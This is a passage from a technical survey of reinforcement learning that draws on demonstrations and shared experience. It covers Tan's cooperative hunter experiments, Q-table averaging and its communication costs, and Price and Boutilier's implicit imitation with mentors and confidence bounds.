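Smart and Kaelbling's *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Robots* (2002) provides better evidence. A real robot had to drive to the end of a corridor, where it received its only reward. At first a simple program steered while the learning system updated its Q-values from the recorded transitions. After 30 runs, and before the robot had practised on its own, the learned policy took significantly fewer steps than the quickest run it had learned from. The program's settings had varied from run to run, so the robot could combine the better parts of different runs. In a second experiment, a person drove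 the robot sloppily with a joystick. After practising on its own, the robot did about as well as the best human driving.

Schaal (1997) reports a less favourable result in *Learning From Demonstration*. He gave a simulated learner five successful demonstrations of swinging a pendulum upright and balancing it. Using them to set the initial value estimates did not speed up learning. Using them to set the initial policy gave the learner a head start, but learning to balance still took just as long. Schaal's explanation is that accurate values require experience of most possible states and actions, and a demonstration covers only a small part of them. His learner used the demonstrations only at the start, whereas Lin's kept replaying them. Schaal's learner also did not have to search for a first reward, because the pendulum's angle affected its reward at every step.

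Demonstrations helped Schaal's learner when it used them to build a model of the pendulum and practised inside the model. It then balanced the pendulum after two or three real trials. In Lin's survival game, replay had worked better than a learned model, but the enemies' random moves made the game much harder to predict than a pendulum.

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, put the comparison in mathematical terms. They consider learners that receive N recorded transitions and cannot practise, in a world with S states where no episode earns more than 1. H = 1/(1 − γ) measures how far ahead rewards count. C measures how well the data cover what the best policy would do, and equals 1 when the data come from that policy. Apart from constant and logarithmic factors, the reward that each learner loses compared with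 the best policy is at most

$$\text{imitation: } \frac{(C-1)H}{2} + \frac{SH}{N}, \qquad \text{valuing: } \sqrt{\frac{CSH}{N}} + \frac{CSH}{N}.$$

If the teacher is imperfect, more demonstrations shrink both terms for valuing towards zero but leave the first term for imitation unchanged. This supports Lin's claim that his agents could surpass a flawed teacher. With a perfect teacher, however, C = 1 and the advantage disappears. In the worst case, no method can then beat imitation by more than logarithmic factors, because the errors come from states that the teacher never visited. Kumar and colleagues find that valuing can still do better with expert data in more favourable worlds, for example where only a few states require exactly the right action.

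The result for valuing actions holds under two conditions. The data must include the actions that the best policy would take, since a learner can't discover a better action from records that don't contain it. The learner must also subtract a penalty from the value of actions it has rarely seen. Lin's agents applied no such penalty and relied on their own trials to correct mistakes.

A large network that learns from demonstrations alone can badly overestimate actions the demonstrations never show. Suppose the corridor lesson never shows turning back at the last step, and the network happens to value that action at 3. When the learner replays the middle step, it computes the target from the highest-valued action at the next step, so the target becomes 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 instead of 0.9. This error then spreads to earlier steps. Ostrovski and colleagues saw their passive agent strongly overestimate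 some actions in about 12 of the 57 games, and the errors grew during training.

A later descendant of Lin's agents, now itself part of the field's history, dealt with this by adding some imitation. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, kept human demonstrations permanently in the replay buffer of a deep Q-learning agent. On these transitions the agent also had to reduce

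$$\max_a\left[Q(s,a) + m(a)\right] - Q(s,a_E),$$

where a_E is the human's action and the margin m(a) is 0 for that action and 0.8 for any other. This quantity reaches zero only when the human's action is valued at least 0.8 above every alternative, which pushes down the guesses for untried actions. Lin had tested a similar correction in his thesis, lowering the value of any action that the network rated above the taught one, or raising the taught one. It seemed to help with three lessons but made little difference with ten, perhaps because some of his taught actions were not optimal.

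Hester and colleagues tested their agent on 42 Atari games, with 3 to 12 human episodes of each. Over the first million steps, it outscored a similar agent without demonstrations in 41 games, and the other agent took 83 million steps on average to catch up. In the two games where they tried removing the imitation term, the agent started much lower and improved more slowly. Two older methods that added demonstrations to the buffer without an imitation term also did worse in both games, so Lin's replay procedure was not enough on its own for deep networks.

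The agent eventually beat the best human episode in 14 games, while an agent trained only to imitate scored below the human in all 42. These results fit Lin's argument, but the count of 14 overstates the benefit of the demonstrations because it includes games such as Pong and Breakout, where ordinary Q-learning was already much better than this player. The adventure game *Hero* is a stronger case, since the agent beat both the human and every earlier published result for a learning agent. In the hardest games, such as *Pitfall* and *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent used the demonstrations more often as training went on, whereas Lin had phased his lessons out. It kept reaching new screens where the human's record was still useful.

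## Hunters that share perceptions, episodes and policies: Tan's experiments of 1993

Lin's agents replayed lessons from a teacher who already knew the task. Tan asked what agents can gain from each other when all of them start as beginners. Whitehead had proved that n agents that watch each other learn faster as n grows, but he did not count the communication this requires. Tan wanted to measure that communication as well as the gain. A group finds rewards sooner than a single agent even if its members ignore each other, so he compared groups that communicated with groups of the same size that did not.

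Tan's hunters could share their current perceptions, the episodes they had been through, or the policies they had learned. Sharing perceptions could improve their final performance, while sharing episodes or policies only helped them learn faster.

### The hunting game

Hunters chase prey across a grid. At each time step, every hunter and prey moves one cell up, down, left or right. The prey move at random. Several agents can stand in the same cell, and in the simpler tasks a hunter captures a prey by sharing its cell. A capture earns the hunter a reward and every other move brings a penalty, so the best policy captures prey fastest.

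A hunter sees prey only within its sight depth. At a depth of 2, it sees a 5 × 5 square of cells centred on itself. Its state is the position (x, y) of the nearest prey relative to the hunter, where x counts cells to the right and y counts cells down, so a prey in the lower left corner gives the state (−2, 2). If the hunter sees no prey, it is in a default state. This makes 5 × 5 + 1 = 26 states, or (2V + 1)² + 1 for a sight depth of V. With four actions per state, the Q-table for a depth of 2 has 104 entries. The state doesn't include the hunter's own place on the grid, so what it learns in one place applies almost anywhere.

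The hunters use Q-learning and choose actions by the same temperature rule as Lin's agents. A trial ends with the first capture, after which the successful hunter starts again from a random cell and any other hunter continues from where it is. Tan counted the steps per trial both during training, when the hunters chose partly at random, and in a test after their performance had settled, when they always took the action with the highest Q-value. Even independent hunters learned to capture prey in far fewer steps than hunters that moved at random, so the remaining question was what communication could add.

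### Sharing what a hunter sees

To separate the effect of seeing more from the effect of practising more, Tan began with one hunter, one prey and a scout that moves at random and cannot capture anything. At each step the scout reports which way it moved and where it sees prey. The hunter knows the scout's starting position relative to its own, so it can track the scout by adding up both agents' moves.

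Suppose the scout is 5 cells to the right of the hunter and 1 cell up, at (5, −1), and reports a prey at (−2, 2) from its own position. The hunter adds the two pairs to get the prey's position relative to itself, (5 − 2, −1 + 2) = (3, 1). This is 3 cells to the right and 1 down, one cell too far for a hunter with a visual depth of 2 to see. If the scout then moves down and the hunter moves right, the scout's relative position becomes (4, 0), and the hunter adds the next report to that. The hunter uses these reports only when it sees no prey itself, so its state remains a single pair of numbers.

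That pair can now take many more values. On a square grid n cells wide, a prey can be up to n − 1 cells away in each direction, so the number of states can rise from (2V + 1)² + 1 to (2n − 1)² + 1, and the hunter has to learn Q-values for all of them. The hunter still needed fewer steps with a scout than without one, in both training and the test, although the extra states could have slowed it down. The gain grew as the scout could see farther. At one of the three scout visual depths that Tan tried, the gain in training was not statistically significant.

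He then let two hunters scout for each other while they chased one prey, and compared them with two independent hunters that had the same sight:

| Sight of the hunters | Mutual scouts in training | Mutual scouts in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Worse | Same |
| Middle | Same | Better |
| Longest | Better | Better |

According to Tan, the worst case occurred because a short-sighted hunter could not stay with a prey long enough for its partner to learn to catch up. The partner sets off towards a prey that then disappears from its state, so it rarely completes the approach it is trying to learn, and it still has the larger table to fill. A hunter with longer sight keeps its prey in view, so the partner can learn the whole route.

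The gain appeared at a shorter sight range in the test than in training. One likely reason is that a distant prey makes little difference to the value of the next move. When the four actions have nearly equal Q-values, the temperature rule used in training picks among them almost at random, and the hunter wastes much of its partner's information. In the test, the hunter always takes the action with the highest Q-value, so even a small difference determines its move.

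In *Using Communication to Reduce Locality in Multi-Robot Learning*, Mataric (1997) used shared perception on real robots. Two six-legged robots had to push a box towards a bright light, and the box was too big for either to deliver alone. Each robot had whiskers that detected contact with the box, and five sensors that gave the direction and rough distance of the light. Neither could sense the other robot or tell which way the box was turned. They pooled their readings by radio, which gave them information about two points along the box.

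The robots took turns in control. The robot in control used the pooled reading, one of 25 possible states, to choose one of 25 pairs of actions, with one action for itself and one for its partner. Because it chose both actions, it could credit the result to the pair. If two robots choose separately and the box moves towards the light, it is unclear whose action helped, or whether one robot was undoing the other's work. This problem does not arise when one hunter can capture a prey alone.

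Both robots learned the intended policy in over 85% of runs, after 7.3 minutes or about 40 attempts on average. Their policies differed because one robot learned to push from the left and the other from the right. Pooled perception was enough for this task, but Mataric gives no figures for robots without a radio, so the experiment does not measure how much it added.

In her other experiment, four robots collected pucks and shared rewards instead of perceptions. She wanted them to make way for each other and to announce where they had found pucks, but a robot gains nothing directly from either habit. Each robot therefore broadcast its current behaviour and its reward to those nearby. A robot that had made way then counted the reward of the robot it had let through as its own, and others could imitate behaviour that had just been rewarded. Mataric justifies using another robot's reward on the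 grounds that two robots in nearly the same place at the same time will probably receive the same reward for the same action. In over 90% of runs all four robots learned both habits, in 20 to 25 minutes on average, and the group collected its pucks faster.

### Sharing episodes and policies

In Tan's next study, the hunters did not share their perceptions. Two hunters chased one prey, and either could capture it alone. Messages could help a hunter learn from hunts it had not taken part in, but could no longer help it find the prey it was chasing.

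After each capture, the successful hunter shared the whole episode with its partner. The partner replayed it from beginning to end and updated its own Q-table, so each hunter learned from its partner's captures as well as its own. Tan estimated that this doubled their experience.

Forward replay propagates a reward to earlier steps more slowly than Lin's backward replay. This matters less for Tan's hunters than it would for a robot in a long corridor, because a hunter with a sight depth of 2 never sees a prey more than four moves away. The part of the episode that shows how to approach the prey is therefore short, and a few captures are enough to propagate the reward through it.

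Another pair of hunters received episodes from an expert that always took the shortest path to the prey. A third pair shared one policy, with both hunters acting from and updating the same Q-table. The last pairs kept separate tables but replaced both with their average every 10, 50 or 200 steps.

All of these pairs learned faster than two independent hunters, and the pair with the expert learned fastest. The differences were statistically significant. Among the methods without an expert, Tan found no conclusive evidence that any was better than the others. The best interval for averaging depended on how far the hunters could see.

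The expert has an advantage because its episode goes straight from the first sight of the prey to the capture, while much of a beginner's episode is aimless wandering. Tan notes that any hunter that has already learned the task could serve as the expert.

In the end, the sharing hunters did no better than the independent ones, as one would expect in so small a world. An independent hunter with 26 states will eventually meet everything that its partner could have described, and the two will then have much the same table. A scout's report is different because it gives the current location of prey the hunter cannot see, which the hunter cannot learn from past experience.

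Tan's graphs make the early lead seem to last longer than it did. They plot the average number of steps over all trials so far, up to 500 trials, so a pair that hunted badly at first keeps a poor average long after it has caught up. This makes it hard to tell when the hunters became equally good.

More recent work has kept the basic arrangement. In *High-fidelity social learning via shared episodic memories enhances collaborative foraging* (2024), four agents on an 11-by-15 grid carry fruit to a nest and share their memories of past episodes. Each agent sees only a 3-by-3 patch of cells. The paper reports that faithful sharing improved the group's foraging.

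### What averaging does to a Q-table

Tan found averaging about as good as the other peer methods, but later researchers had less success with it because an average gives an agent that knows nothing the same weight as an experienced one.

Suppose one hunter has learned that a move is worth 0.8, while its partner has never tried the move and still has the initial estimate of 0. After averaging, both have 0.4. The partner has gained a rough estimate, but the experienced hunter's estimate has been halved. If the experienced hunter had sent an episode instead, the partner would have raised its estimate and the sender's would have stayed at 0.8.

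Frequent averaging also slows learning. Suppose two hunters both have a value of 2 for some action, and one has an experience that gives a new estimate of 4. With a learning rate of 0.5, that hunter raises its value to 3. If the hunters use a common table, both now have 3. If they average separate tables, both have (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5. With n hunters that average after every step, each experience has only 1/n of its normal effect. This helps explain why Cunningham and Cao, in *Non-Reciprocating Sharing Methods in Cooperative Q-Learning Environments*, use a common table as the upper bound against which they measure other methods.

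Averaging has an advantage when both hunters have tried an action equally often but got different results because the prey moves randomly. The average is then a more reliable estimate than either hunter's own. Averaging therefore suits agents with similar experience, although they also have the least to learn from each other.

In *Expertness Based Cooperative Q-Learning*, Ahmadabadi and Asadpour (2002) had three hunters of this kind combine their Q-tables at intervals over 1,000 trials. They weighted each table by a measure of its owner's experience, but the hunters had practised equally, so the result was close to a plain average. Sharing sometimes helped a little when the prey moved at random, but it made no difference or did slight harm when the prey fled from the hunters.

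This result seems to conflict with Tan's, but the two experiments differed in when the hunters shared. Ahmadabadi and Asadpour's hunters combined their tables only once every 50 trials, whereas Tan's longest interval was 200 steps. Since Tan's gains came early in training, hunters that wait many trials before they first share may miss most of the benefit. Ahmadabadi and Asadpour's world was also more complicated, with hunters that turned and changed speed.

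Ahmadabadi and Asadpour also tried to reduce communication by sending only the positive entries of each table, or only the negative ones, and treating the rest as zero. Both versions did significant harm. The zeros make bad actions with large negative values look harmless and good actions with positive values look useless, so an agent that receives part of a table needs to know which entries are missing.

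Averaging harms performance most when each agent knows a different part of the world. Blackmore's *Co-operative Q-Learning* describes an experiment by Eshgh and Ahmadabadi in which three robots learned in three sections of a maze, each with its own goal. With plain averaging, the robots did significantly worse than robots that had learned alone, because in each section the average combined the figures of one robot that knew the way with those of two that had hardly been there. When the robots gave more weight to the one that had learned in that section, they needed less than half as many steps to reach a goal.

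A combined table can also have faults that none of the original tables had. Blackmore found that agents with combined tables often walked in circles. The values in one cell came from one agent and those in the next cell from another, so each cell could appear to be the best move from the other. Agents that kept learning escaped because they lost points on every lap, which lowered the values that kept them there. Those that had stopped learning stayed in the loop until a random slip freed them, and performed dismally.

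A simple repair is experience counting, in which each agent records how often it has tried each action in each state, and the whole group adopts the value held by the agent with the most tries. In the example above, both hunters would end up with 0.8. Cunningham and Cao describe this as better than averaging and adapt it for an agent whose partners let it read their Q-tables but do not otherwise cooperate. The agent looks for entries that have changed since the last step and counts each change as one experience. In tests on a small maze with up to eight agents, their new methods improved on learning alone, and the versions based on counting did best overall among them.

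### When a common table helps and when it hurts

A shared table avoids the losses of averaging, but it makes all the agents that use it behave alike. Berenji and Vengerov, in *Cooperation and Coordination Between Fuzzy Reinforcement Learning Agents*, show when this is a problem.

Their agents moved about a 20-by-20 grid that always held ten opportunities, each with a reward of up to 100 and a limited lifetime. An agent chose which to pursue based on the distance, the reward, the expected lifetime and the roughness of the ground in between. The agents judged each opportunity separately and had only an approximate measure of the ground, which kept changing. The same description could therefore lead to different results for reasons an agent could not see.

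Berenji and Vengerov first gave each agent its own world. They found that K agents that shared one table for N steps each did better than K independent agents that had K × N steps each. Every table, shared or independent, was based on K × N steps, so the amount of experience alone does not explain the difference. The advantage grew as the hidden part of the costs became more important. A plausible explanation is that one agent's successive steps take place in much the same hidden circumstances, while the same number of steps from several worlds covers more variety, so the estimates depend less on one agent's luck.

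When the agents shared a table in the same world, they did much worse than independent agents. Agents with the same table tend to prefer the same opportunities, and only the first to arrive collects the reward. A procedure for dividing the opportunities among them did not prevent the loss in performance. Berenji and Vengerov then set up two parallel worlds and let each agent share a table with a counterpart in the other world instead of with its rivals, and sharing helped again.

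Tan's two hunters also shared a table in a single world, but they lost little by behaving alike because they had only one prey to chase.

### The cost in messages

Tan calculated an upper bound on how much information each hunter sends per step. Let E be the number of bits needed to describe one step of an episode: what the hunter saw, what it did and what reward it received. With a common policy, one hunter keeps the table. The other sends what it sees, receives an action in return, and reports the reward, so the bound is E. With episodes, each hunter sends its steps to the N − 1 others, which gives

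$$(N-1)\,E.$$

With averaging, each hunter sends a whole policy of size P to the others, F times per step:

$$(N-1)\,P\,F, \qquad P = \text{states} \times \text{actions} \times \text{bits per entry}.$$

F is 1/10 if the hunters average every 10 steps. Each entry has to identify a state and an action and give the Q-value.

For two hunters with a sight depth of 2, five bits can encode which of the 26 states a hunter is in, two bits which of the four actions it took, and one bit whether the result was a capture, so E is 8 bits. If a Q-value takes 16 bits, each entry takes 5 + 2 + 16 = 23 bits, and the policy takes 104 × 23 = 2,392 bits.

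| What two hunters share | Bits per hunter per step |
|---|---|
| Current sight and action | 7 |
| One common policy | 8 |
| Episodes | 8 |
| Policies, averaged every 10 steps | 239 |
| Policies, averaged every 50 steps | 48 |
| Policies, averaged every 200 steps | 12 |

The number of bits needed to share a policy rises quickly with the size of the table. At a sight depth of 4, an episode step takes 10 bits instead of 8, while a policy takes 8,200 bits instead of 2,392. Tan therefore recommends exchanging policies only if they are small and the hunters can find a suitable interval between exchanges.

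The choice between sharing episodes and using a common policy depends on the size of the group. For two hunters, the bounds on communication are equal. For ten, each hunter might send 72 bits per step to share its episodes but still only 8 to use a common policy. However, a hunter without its own table has to wait for an answer before every move, while an episode can arrive late and still be useful.

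### Hunters with different sight

Tan lets hunters with different sight depths exchange episodes but not policies, because their tables don't match. A hunter with a sight depth of 2 has a table of 26 states, and one with a depth of 4 has 82, so most rows in the larger table have no counterpart in the smaller one. Both tables have a default row for "no prey in sight", but for the short-sighted hunter this includes a prey 3 cells away, which the other hunter would see and chase. An average of the two rows would describe neither hunter's situation. Even where both tables have a row for the same position, the values can rightly differ, because if the prey slips 3 cells away, one hunter can follow it and the other has to search again.

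Suppose the long-sighted hunter sends an episode in which it saw a prey at (3, 1), moved right, and then saw it at (2, 1). The short-sighted hunter can translate the first position into "no prey in sight" and keep the second as it is, which gives it a transition it could have had itself. Translating in the other direction is harder. When the short-sighted hunter reports that it saw nothing, the long-sighted hunter cannot tell whether a prey was 3 cells away or nowhere near, so it should replay only the steps with prey in sight.

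Tan did not report testing this exchange between hunters with different sight. His evidence comes from an expert hunter that chose its moves differently from the novices. The expert followed a fixed rule and needed no Q-table, so it had nothing to average with theirs. But its episodes had the same form as any other hunter's, and the novices learned from them without difficulty.

Episodes and policies also differ in how selective the receiving hunter can be. With a common table, a hunter has to accept every change its partner makes. A hunter that receives a separate policy can choose what to take from it. Tan suggests, but did not test, that it might follow the other's policy only where it has little confidence in its own actions.

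### Prey that take two hunters to capture

In the final study, a prey counts as captured only when both hunters are in its cell or next to it. A hunter that cannot see its partner therefore lacks information it needs to choose well, and learning faster does not make up for this.

Tan began with two hunters and two prey. Independent hunters learned to go straight for the nearest prey. They captured it if both happened to choose the same one, but otherwise each waited beside its own prey and collected penalties. Their performance kept fluctuating and never became good.

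A hunter that sees only the prey learns Q-values that mix two situations. Suppose that staying close to a prey is worth 0.8 when the partner is near and −0.4 when the partner is far away. The hunter has one entry for both cases, and if the two cases are equally common, the entry settles around 0.2. This is too low when the partner is near and too high when it is far away, and further practice cannot correct it. The partner is also learning, so the proportion of the two cases keeps changing.

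Tan therefore added the partner's position to the hunter's state, which became two pairs of numbers, one for the nearest prey and one for the partner. For a sight depth of 2, this raises the number of states from 26 to as many as 26 × 26 = 676. A second partner would raise it to 17,576. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of agents tracked, and the hunter has to try its actions in each state before it can act well there. Tan suggests limiting the growth by having each hunter attend only to the nearest prey or partner.

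As expected, the hunters that saw each other started more slowly than the independent ones but ended up needing far fewer steps. Tan also let hunters send each other their locations and what they saw, as the mutual scouts had done. Positions beyond a hunter's own sight now counted as separate states, so these hunters started even more slowly, but they ended up doing best of all.

With only one prey, independent hunters again did worse than hunters that could see each other, even though they could not choose different targets and might have been expected to do well by simply walking up to the prey. Hunters that also shared what they saw did best. Tan infers that the cooperating hunters had learned to approach in a coordinated way, somewhat like herding, but he could not identify the patterns from their behaviour.

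These tasks took much longer to learn. Tan plotted them over 10,000 trials, compared with 500 for the hunters that shared episodes and policies. The plots show typical runs instead of averages, so they are better evidence for the order in which the methods finished than for exactly when one overtook another.

Tan did not combine the two kinds of sharing by letting partners in the joint task replay each other's episodes. This could have helped, because a hunter with 676 states has much more to gain from a second source of experience than one with 26. Each hunter could also have interpreted the other's record easily, since both described the prey and the partner in the same way. But an episode from early in training records how well a position worked with an unskilled partner, so it could mislead a hunter whose partner has since improved.

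## Choosing among several mentors by expected value: Price and Boutilier

Tan's hunters sent each other messages about what they had seen and done. Many agents have no partner that will do this, because programs from different developers may lack a common language and a competitor has good reason to keep its skills to itself. Price and Boutilier designed a learner that only needs a clear view of another agent. They call the learner an observer and the agent it watches a mentor, even if the mentor doesn't know it is being watched.

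Their method, implicit imitation, also lets the observer choose between its own experience and that of any number of mentors. In each state, it uses whichever source gives the highest expected value. The basic version assumes that the observer can do whatever a mentor does in a given state.

### What the observer sees

Price and Boutilier's observer sees only the mentor's successive states, whereas Whitehead's watcher recognised every action and reward. When actions have random outcomes, the states don't reveal which action the mentor took, because a mentor that tries to go north may slip and move east. The observer doesn't see the mentor's rewards either, but it knows its own reward function from the start, including the reward for states it has never visited. Price and Boutilier justify this assumption by pointing out that a designer can often say in advance what counts as success, even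 when nobody can say how each action will turn out. The observer therefore only has to learn how actions change the state, and the mentor's movements are evidence about that.

The observer builds a model of the world and calculates values from it, whereas most of the agents described so far changed their Q-values directly after each transition. For its own actions, it counts how often action a led from state s to state s′ and turns the counts into an estimated probability, P_o(s′|s,a). For the mentor, it keeps a simpler estimate, P_m(s′|s), which leaves out the action. If the mentor has left a cell ten times and gone to the cell on the right nine of those times, the estimate for that move is 0.9. This only works if the mentor follows a fixed policy.

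The observer can now calculate what it would earn by behaving like the mentor:

$$V_m(s) = R_o(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_m(s'|s)\,V_m(s').$$

The probabilities describe the mentor's movements, but the reward R_o is the observer's, so the two can have different goals.

### One more option in every state

If an agent knows the probabilities, it can calculate a state's value as the reward for being there plus the discounted value of what follows from the best action. This is the Bellman equation. Price and Boutilier's augmented version adds the mentor's behaviour as one more option:

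$$V(s) = R_o(s) + \gamma \max\left\{\max_{a}\sum_{s'} P_o(s'|s,a)\,V(s'),\ \ \sum_{s'} P_m(s'|s)\,V(s')\right\}.$$

The extra term doesn't change the maximum when the probabilities are correct. Suppose the observer's four moves in some cell are worth 3, 8, 2 and 1, and the mentor always makes the move worth 8. The observer can make that move too, so the mentor's term is also 8 and the maximum is still 8. If the mentor sometimes acts at random, its term is an average of the values of several moves, which can't exceed the highest value.

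Early in learning, the observer's probabilities are far from correct. In Price and Boutilier's grid worlds, it starts by assuming that any action is equally likely to lead to each of nine cells, its current cell and the eight around it. Suppose one neighbour is worth 9 and the other cells are worth nothing. With γ = 0.9, every action appears to be worth 0.9 × 9/9 = 0.9, so the observer has no reason to prefer one over another. But if it has seen the mentor go from here to the valuable cell nine times out of ten, it can use those frequencies to value the mentor's action at 0.9 × 0.9 × 9 = 7.29. The observer can then raise its estimate for this cell, and for the cells that lead to it, before it has made any moves there.

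The observer usually has more data on the mentor's choice than on any action of its own. A skilled mentor keeps returning to the same cells and does the same thing each time it visits one, while a beginner wanders and divides its visits among its actions. If the mentor has passed through a cell 40 times and the observer 8 times, the observer has seen the mentor's move 40 times but has tried each of its own four actions only about twice.

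The same idea can work with a Q-table. Price and Boutilier suggest adding an imaginary action m, which stands for whatever the mentor does. When the mentor moves from s to s′, the observer updates Q(s, m) with the ordinary Q-learning rule, using its own reward instead of the mentor's. It also counts m among the possible next actions.

### From values to moves

The augmented equation can give a state a high value without identifying the action that earns it. When the mentor's option looks best, the observer has to guess which of its own actions matches. It picks the one whose results, as far as it knows, most resemble the mentor's:

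$$\kappa(s) = \arg\min_a \left\{-\sum_{s'} P_o(s'|s,a)\,\log P_m(s'|s)\right\}.$$

The sum is small if the action usually leads where the mentor usually goes. Price and Boutilier describe this as minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The formula omits the part of that measure that depends on how unpredictable the outcome of the observer's own action is. In their grid worlds, the outcomes of all four moves are about equally unpredictable, so the omission should matter only while the observer's estimates are still rough.

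The observer's early guesses are often wrong because it has learned little about what its own actions do. It also sometimes acts at random, less often as it learns, and this eventually shows it where each action leads. A wrong action can take it off the mentor's route to cells where it has no guidance. Price and Boutilier found that mentors gave broader guidance when they acted partly at random, or when the world was moderately unpredictable, because they visited more states.

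The observer also learns while it is only watching. Price and Boutilier built their method into prioritized sweeping, an existing technique for agents with a model. After each transition, such an agent recalculates the value of the state it has just left, then the values of a fixed number of other states, starting with those the change is likely to affect most. The observer does the same after each of the mentor's transitions, so it concentrates its calculations where it is getting new data. If the mentor tends to visit rewarding places, high values spread from there into the region the observer knows. All values start at zero, which is below any reward in most of the test worlds, so states along a mentor's path to a reward end up with higher values than the states around them.

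### When to distrust a mentor

In a cell that the mentor has never visited, P_m is only the observer's initial guess, and after one or two visits it is little better. If the estimate is too optimistic, the maximum will select it. The observer can't send the mentor there to check, so the mistake can last a long time. In *Implicit Imitation in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, the first account of the method, Price and Boutilier attribute the problem partly to taking a maximum and partly to using average estimates that ignore reliability.

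Their remedy is to compare cautious estimates. For its own best action and for the mentor's option, the observer calculates a lower bound,

$$V^- = V - c\,\sigma,$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the estimate and c sets how heavily uncertainty counts. If its own lower bound is higher, the observer ignores the mentor in that state. The penalty affects only this choice. Afterwards, the observer stores the winner's ordinary estimate, not the lower bound.

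Price and Boutilier choose c using Chebyshev's inequality, which guarantees that at least 1 − 1/c² of any distribution lies within c standard deviations of its mean. For c = 5, that is at least 96%. The inequality doesn't require a normal distribution, which matters because estimates from a few observations are far from normal.

The deviation depends on how uncertain each transition probability is:

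$$\sigma^2(s,a) = \gamma^2 \sum_{s'} \sigma^2_{\text{model}}(s,a,s')\,V(s')^2.$$

The formula treats the errors in the probabilities as independent, but the probabilities must add up to 1, so if one is too high, others are too low. When the next states all have the same positive value, these errors cancel and the expected value of the next state is certain, yet the formula still imposes a penalty. In *Imitation and Reinforcement Learning in Agents with Heterogeneous Actions*, Price and Boutilier therefore call the result a conservative overestimate and the bounds "crude but sufficient".

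The formula for σ²_model seems to contain a mistake. Let α be the number of times an action led to a particular next state, and β the number of times it led elsewhere, including any imaginary observations that represent the initial guess. The uncertainty about that one probability then follows a beta distribution, whose variance, as MathWorld's *Beta Distribution* gives it, is on the left. On the right is Equation 8 of the 2003 paper, at least as one digital copy has it:

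$$\frac{\alpha\beta}{(\alpha+\beta)^2(\alpha+\beta+1)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\alpha+\beta}{(\alpha+\beta)^2+(\alpha+\beta+1)}.$$

The version on the right has plus signs where two multiplications belong, one in the numerator and one in the denominator. It could be a printing or copying error, since the paper says that it uses the variance of a Dirichlet distribution, which for a single probability is the beta variance. The two versions give quite different numbers:

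| Times the action led to the state | Standard variance | Equation 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 out of 10 | 0.0227 | 0.090 |
| 9 out of 10 | 0.0082 | 0.090 |
| 90 out of 100 | 0.0009 | 0.010 |

Both standard deviations shrink as observations accumulate, so either would favour the source with more data. But Equation 8 depends only on the total number of observations, so it gives a nearly certain result the same standard deviation as a coin toss. Its standard deviation is also at least about twice as large as the other. An observer that used Equation 8 would penalise mentors more for the same record, but it would also penalise its own actions more, so the choice between them could shift in either direction.

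### Two mentors in the same state

With several mentors, the observer keeps a separate record of each and takes the highest value among its own actions and all the mentors in the set M:

$$V(s) = R_o(s) + \gamma \max\left\{\max_{a}\sum_{s'} P_o(s'|s,a)\,V(s'),\ \ \max_{m\in M}\sum_{s'} P_m(s'|s)\,V(s')\right\}.$$

The observer makes this choice separately in each state, so it doesn't have to decide which mentor is best overall. It can follow one mentor until that mentor's path crosses another's, then follow the second, even if neither has travelled the whole route.

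The confidence test is harder to apply to several mentors than to one. Suppose that in some state the observer has these estimates, and c = 1:

| Source | Expected value | Standard deviation | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer's own best action | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Mentor A | 7.2 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| Mentor B | 6.3 | 0.5 | 5.8 |

Without the test, the observer picks A and stores a value of 7.2, although that figure is little more than a guess. In Price and Boutilier's procedure, the observer first finds the mentor with the highest expected value and then tests that mentor against its own experience. It picks A, rejects it because A's lower bound of 2.2 is below the observer's 3.0, and keeps its own value of 4.5. B's lower bound of 5.8 would have passed easily, but the observer never tests B because A's less reliable estimate was higher.

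The observer could avoid this by comparing the lower bounds of all the sources at once. It would then choose B and store 6.3. B has a higher expected value and a smaller deviation than the observer's own action, and it beats A for any c above 0.2, so c doesn't need to be chosen carefully. Price and Boutilier acknowledge the flaw and say that the observer should ideally consider confidence when comparing mentors, but they left this out for simplicity.

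Price and Boutilier are also inconsistent about what they tested. When describing the method, they say they will try several mentors without confidence testing, but when describing the experiment, they say the observer used confidence testing. Both could be true if the observer compared the mentors by expected value alone and then tested only the one with the highest value.

### The grid-world experiments

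Price and Boutilier tested the method in six sets of simulated mazes and open grids. The agents could move north, south, east or west but did not know at first which action moved them in which direction. Each mentor already knew its task and made a random move about 1% of the time. A control agent used the same learning method and similar settings but had no mentor. The main measure was the number of times an agent had reached its goal in the last 1,000 steps, averaged over ten runs.

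The simplest world was an open 10-by-10 grid. An agent that reached the far corner received a reward of 1 and returned to the start. One move in ten went in an unintended direction. Both agents ended up with the same values, but the observer improved much faster while the control agent was still exploring. On a 13-by-13 grid, the observer's total advantage was greater. Price and Boutilier connect this with Whitehead's analysis, since the larger grid has 69% more cells to search but the shortest route grows only from 18 moves to 24. When four moves in ten went wrong instead of one, the advantage shrank, because an observer that often slips can make less use of a good route, but it did not disappear.

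The benefit was largest in a 25-by-25 maze with 286 obstacles, where the solution was a winding path of 133 steps with dead ends up to 22 steps long. The observer had reliable values after about 20,000 steps, by which time the control agent had not yet reached the goal. The control agent needed about 200,000 steps, or about 150,000 according to Price and Boutilier's earlier account. It was then reaching only four goals per 1,000 steps, compared with a best possible rate of about six, because it was still exploring. Learning with a mentor was therefore roughly seven to ten times as fast. This figure excludes the mentor's steps, so it measures what the observer saved, not the total experience both agents needed.

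#### A trap for trusting observers

To test the confidence measure, Price and Boutilier built a world where the initial guesses were misleading. On a 10-by-10 grid, four cells with a reward of 5 lay behind obstacles and could be reached only by moving diagonally, which none of the agents could do. The observer initially gave every neighbouring cell, including the diagonal ones, a probability of 1/9. With the discount of 0.9 from the first experiment, a cell diagonally next to a reward would seem to be worth at least 0.9 × 5/9 = 0.5. The real goal had a reward of 1 but was 18 moves away, so from the start it was worth only about 0.15.

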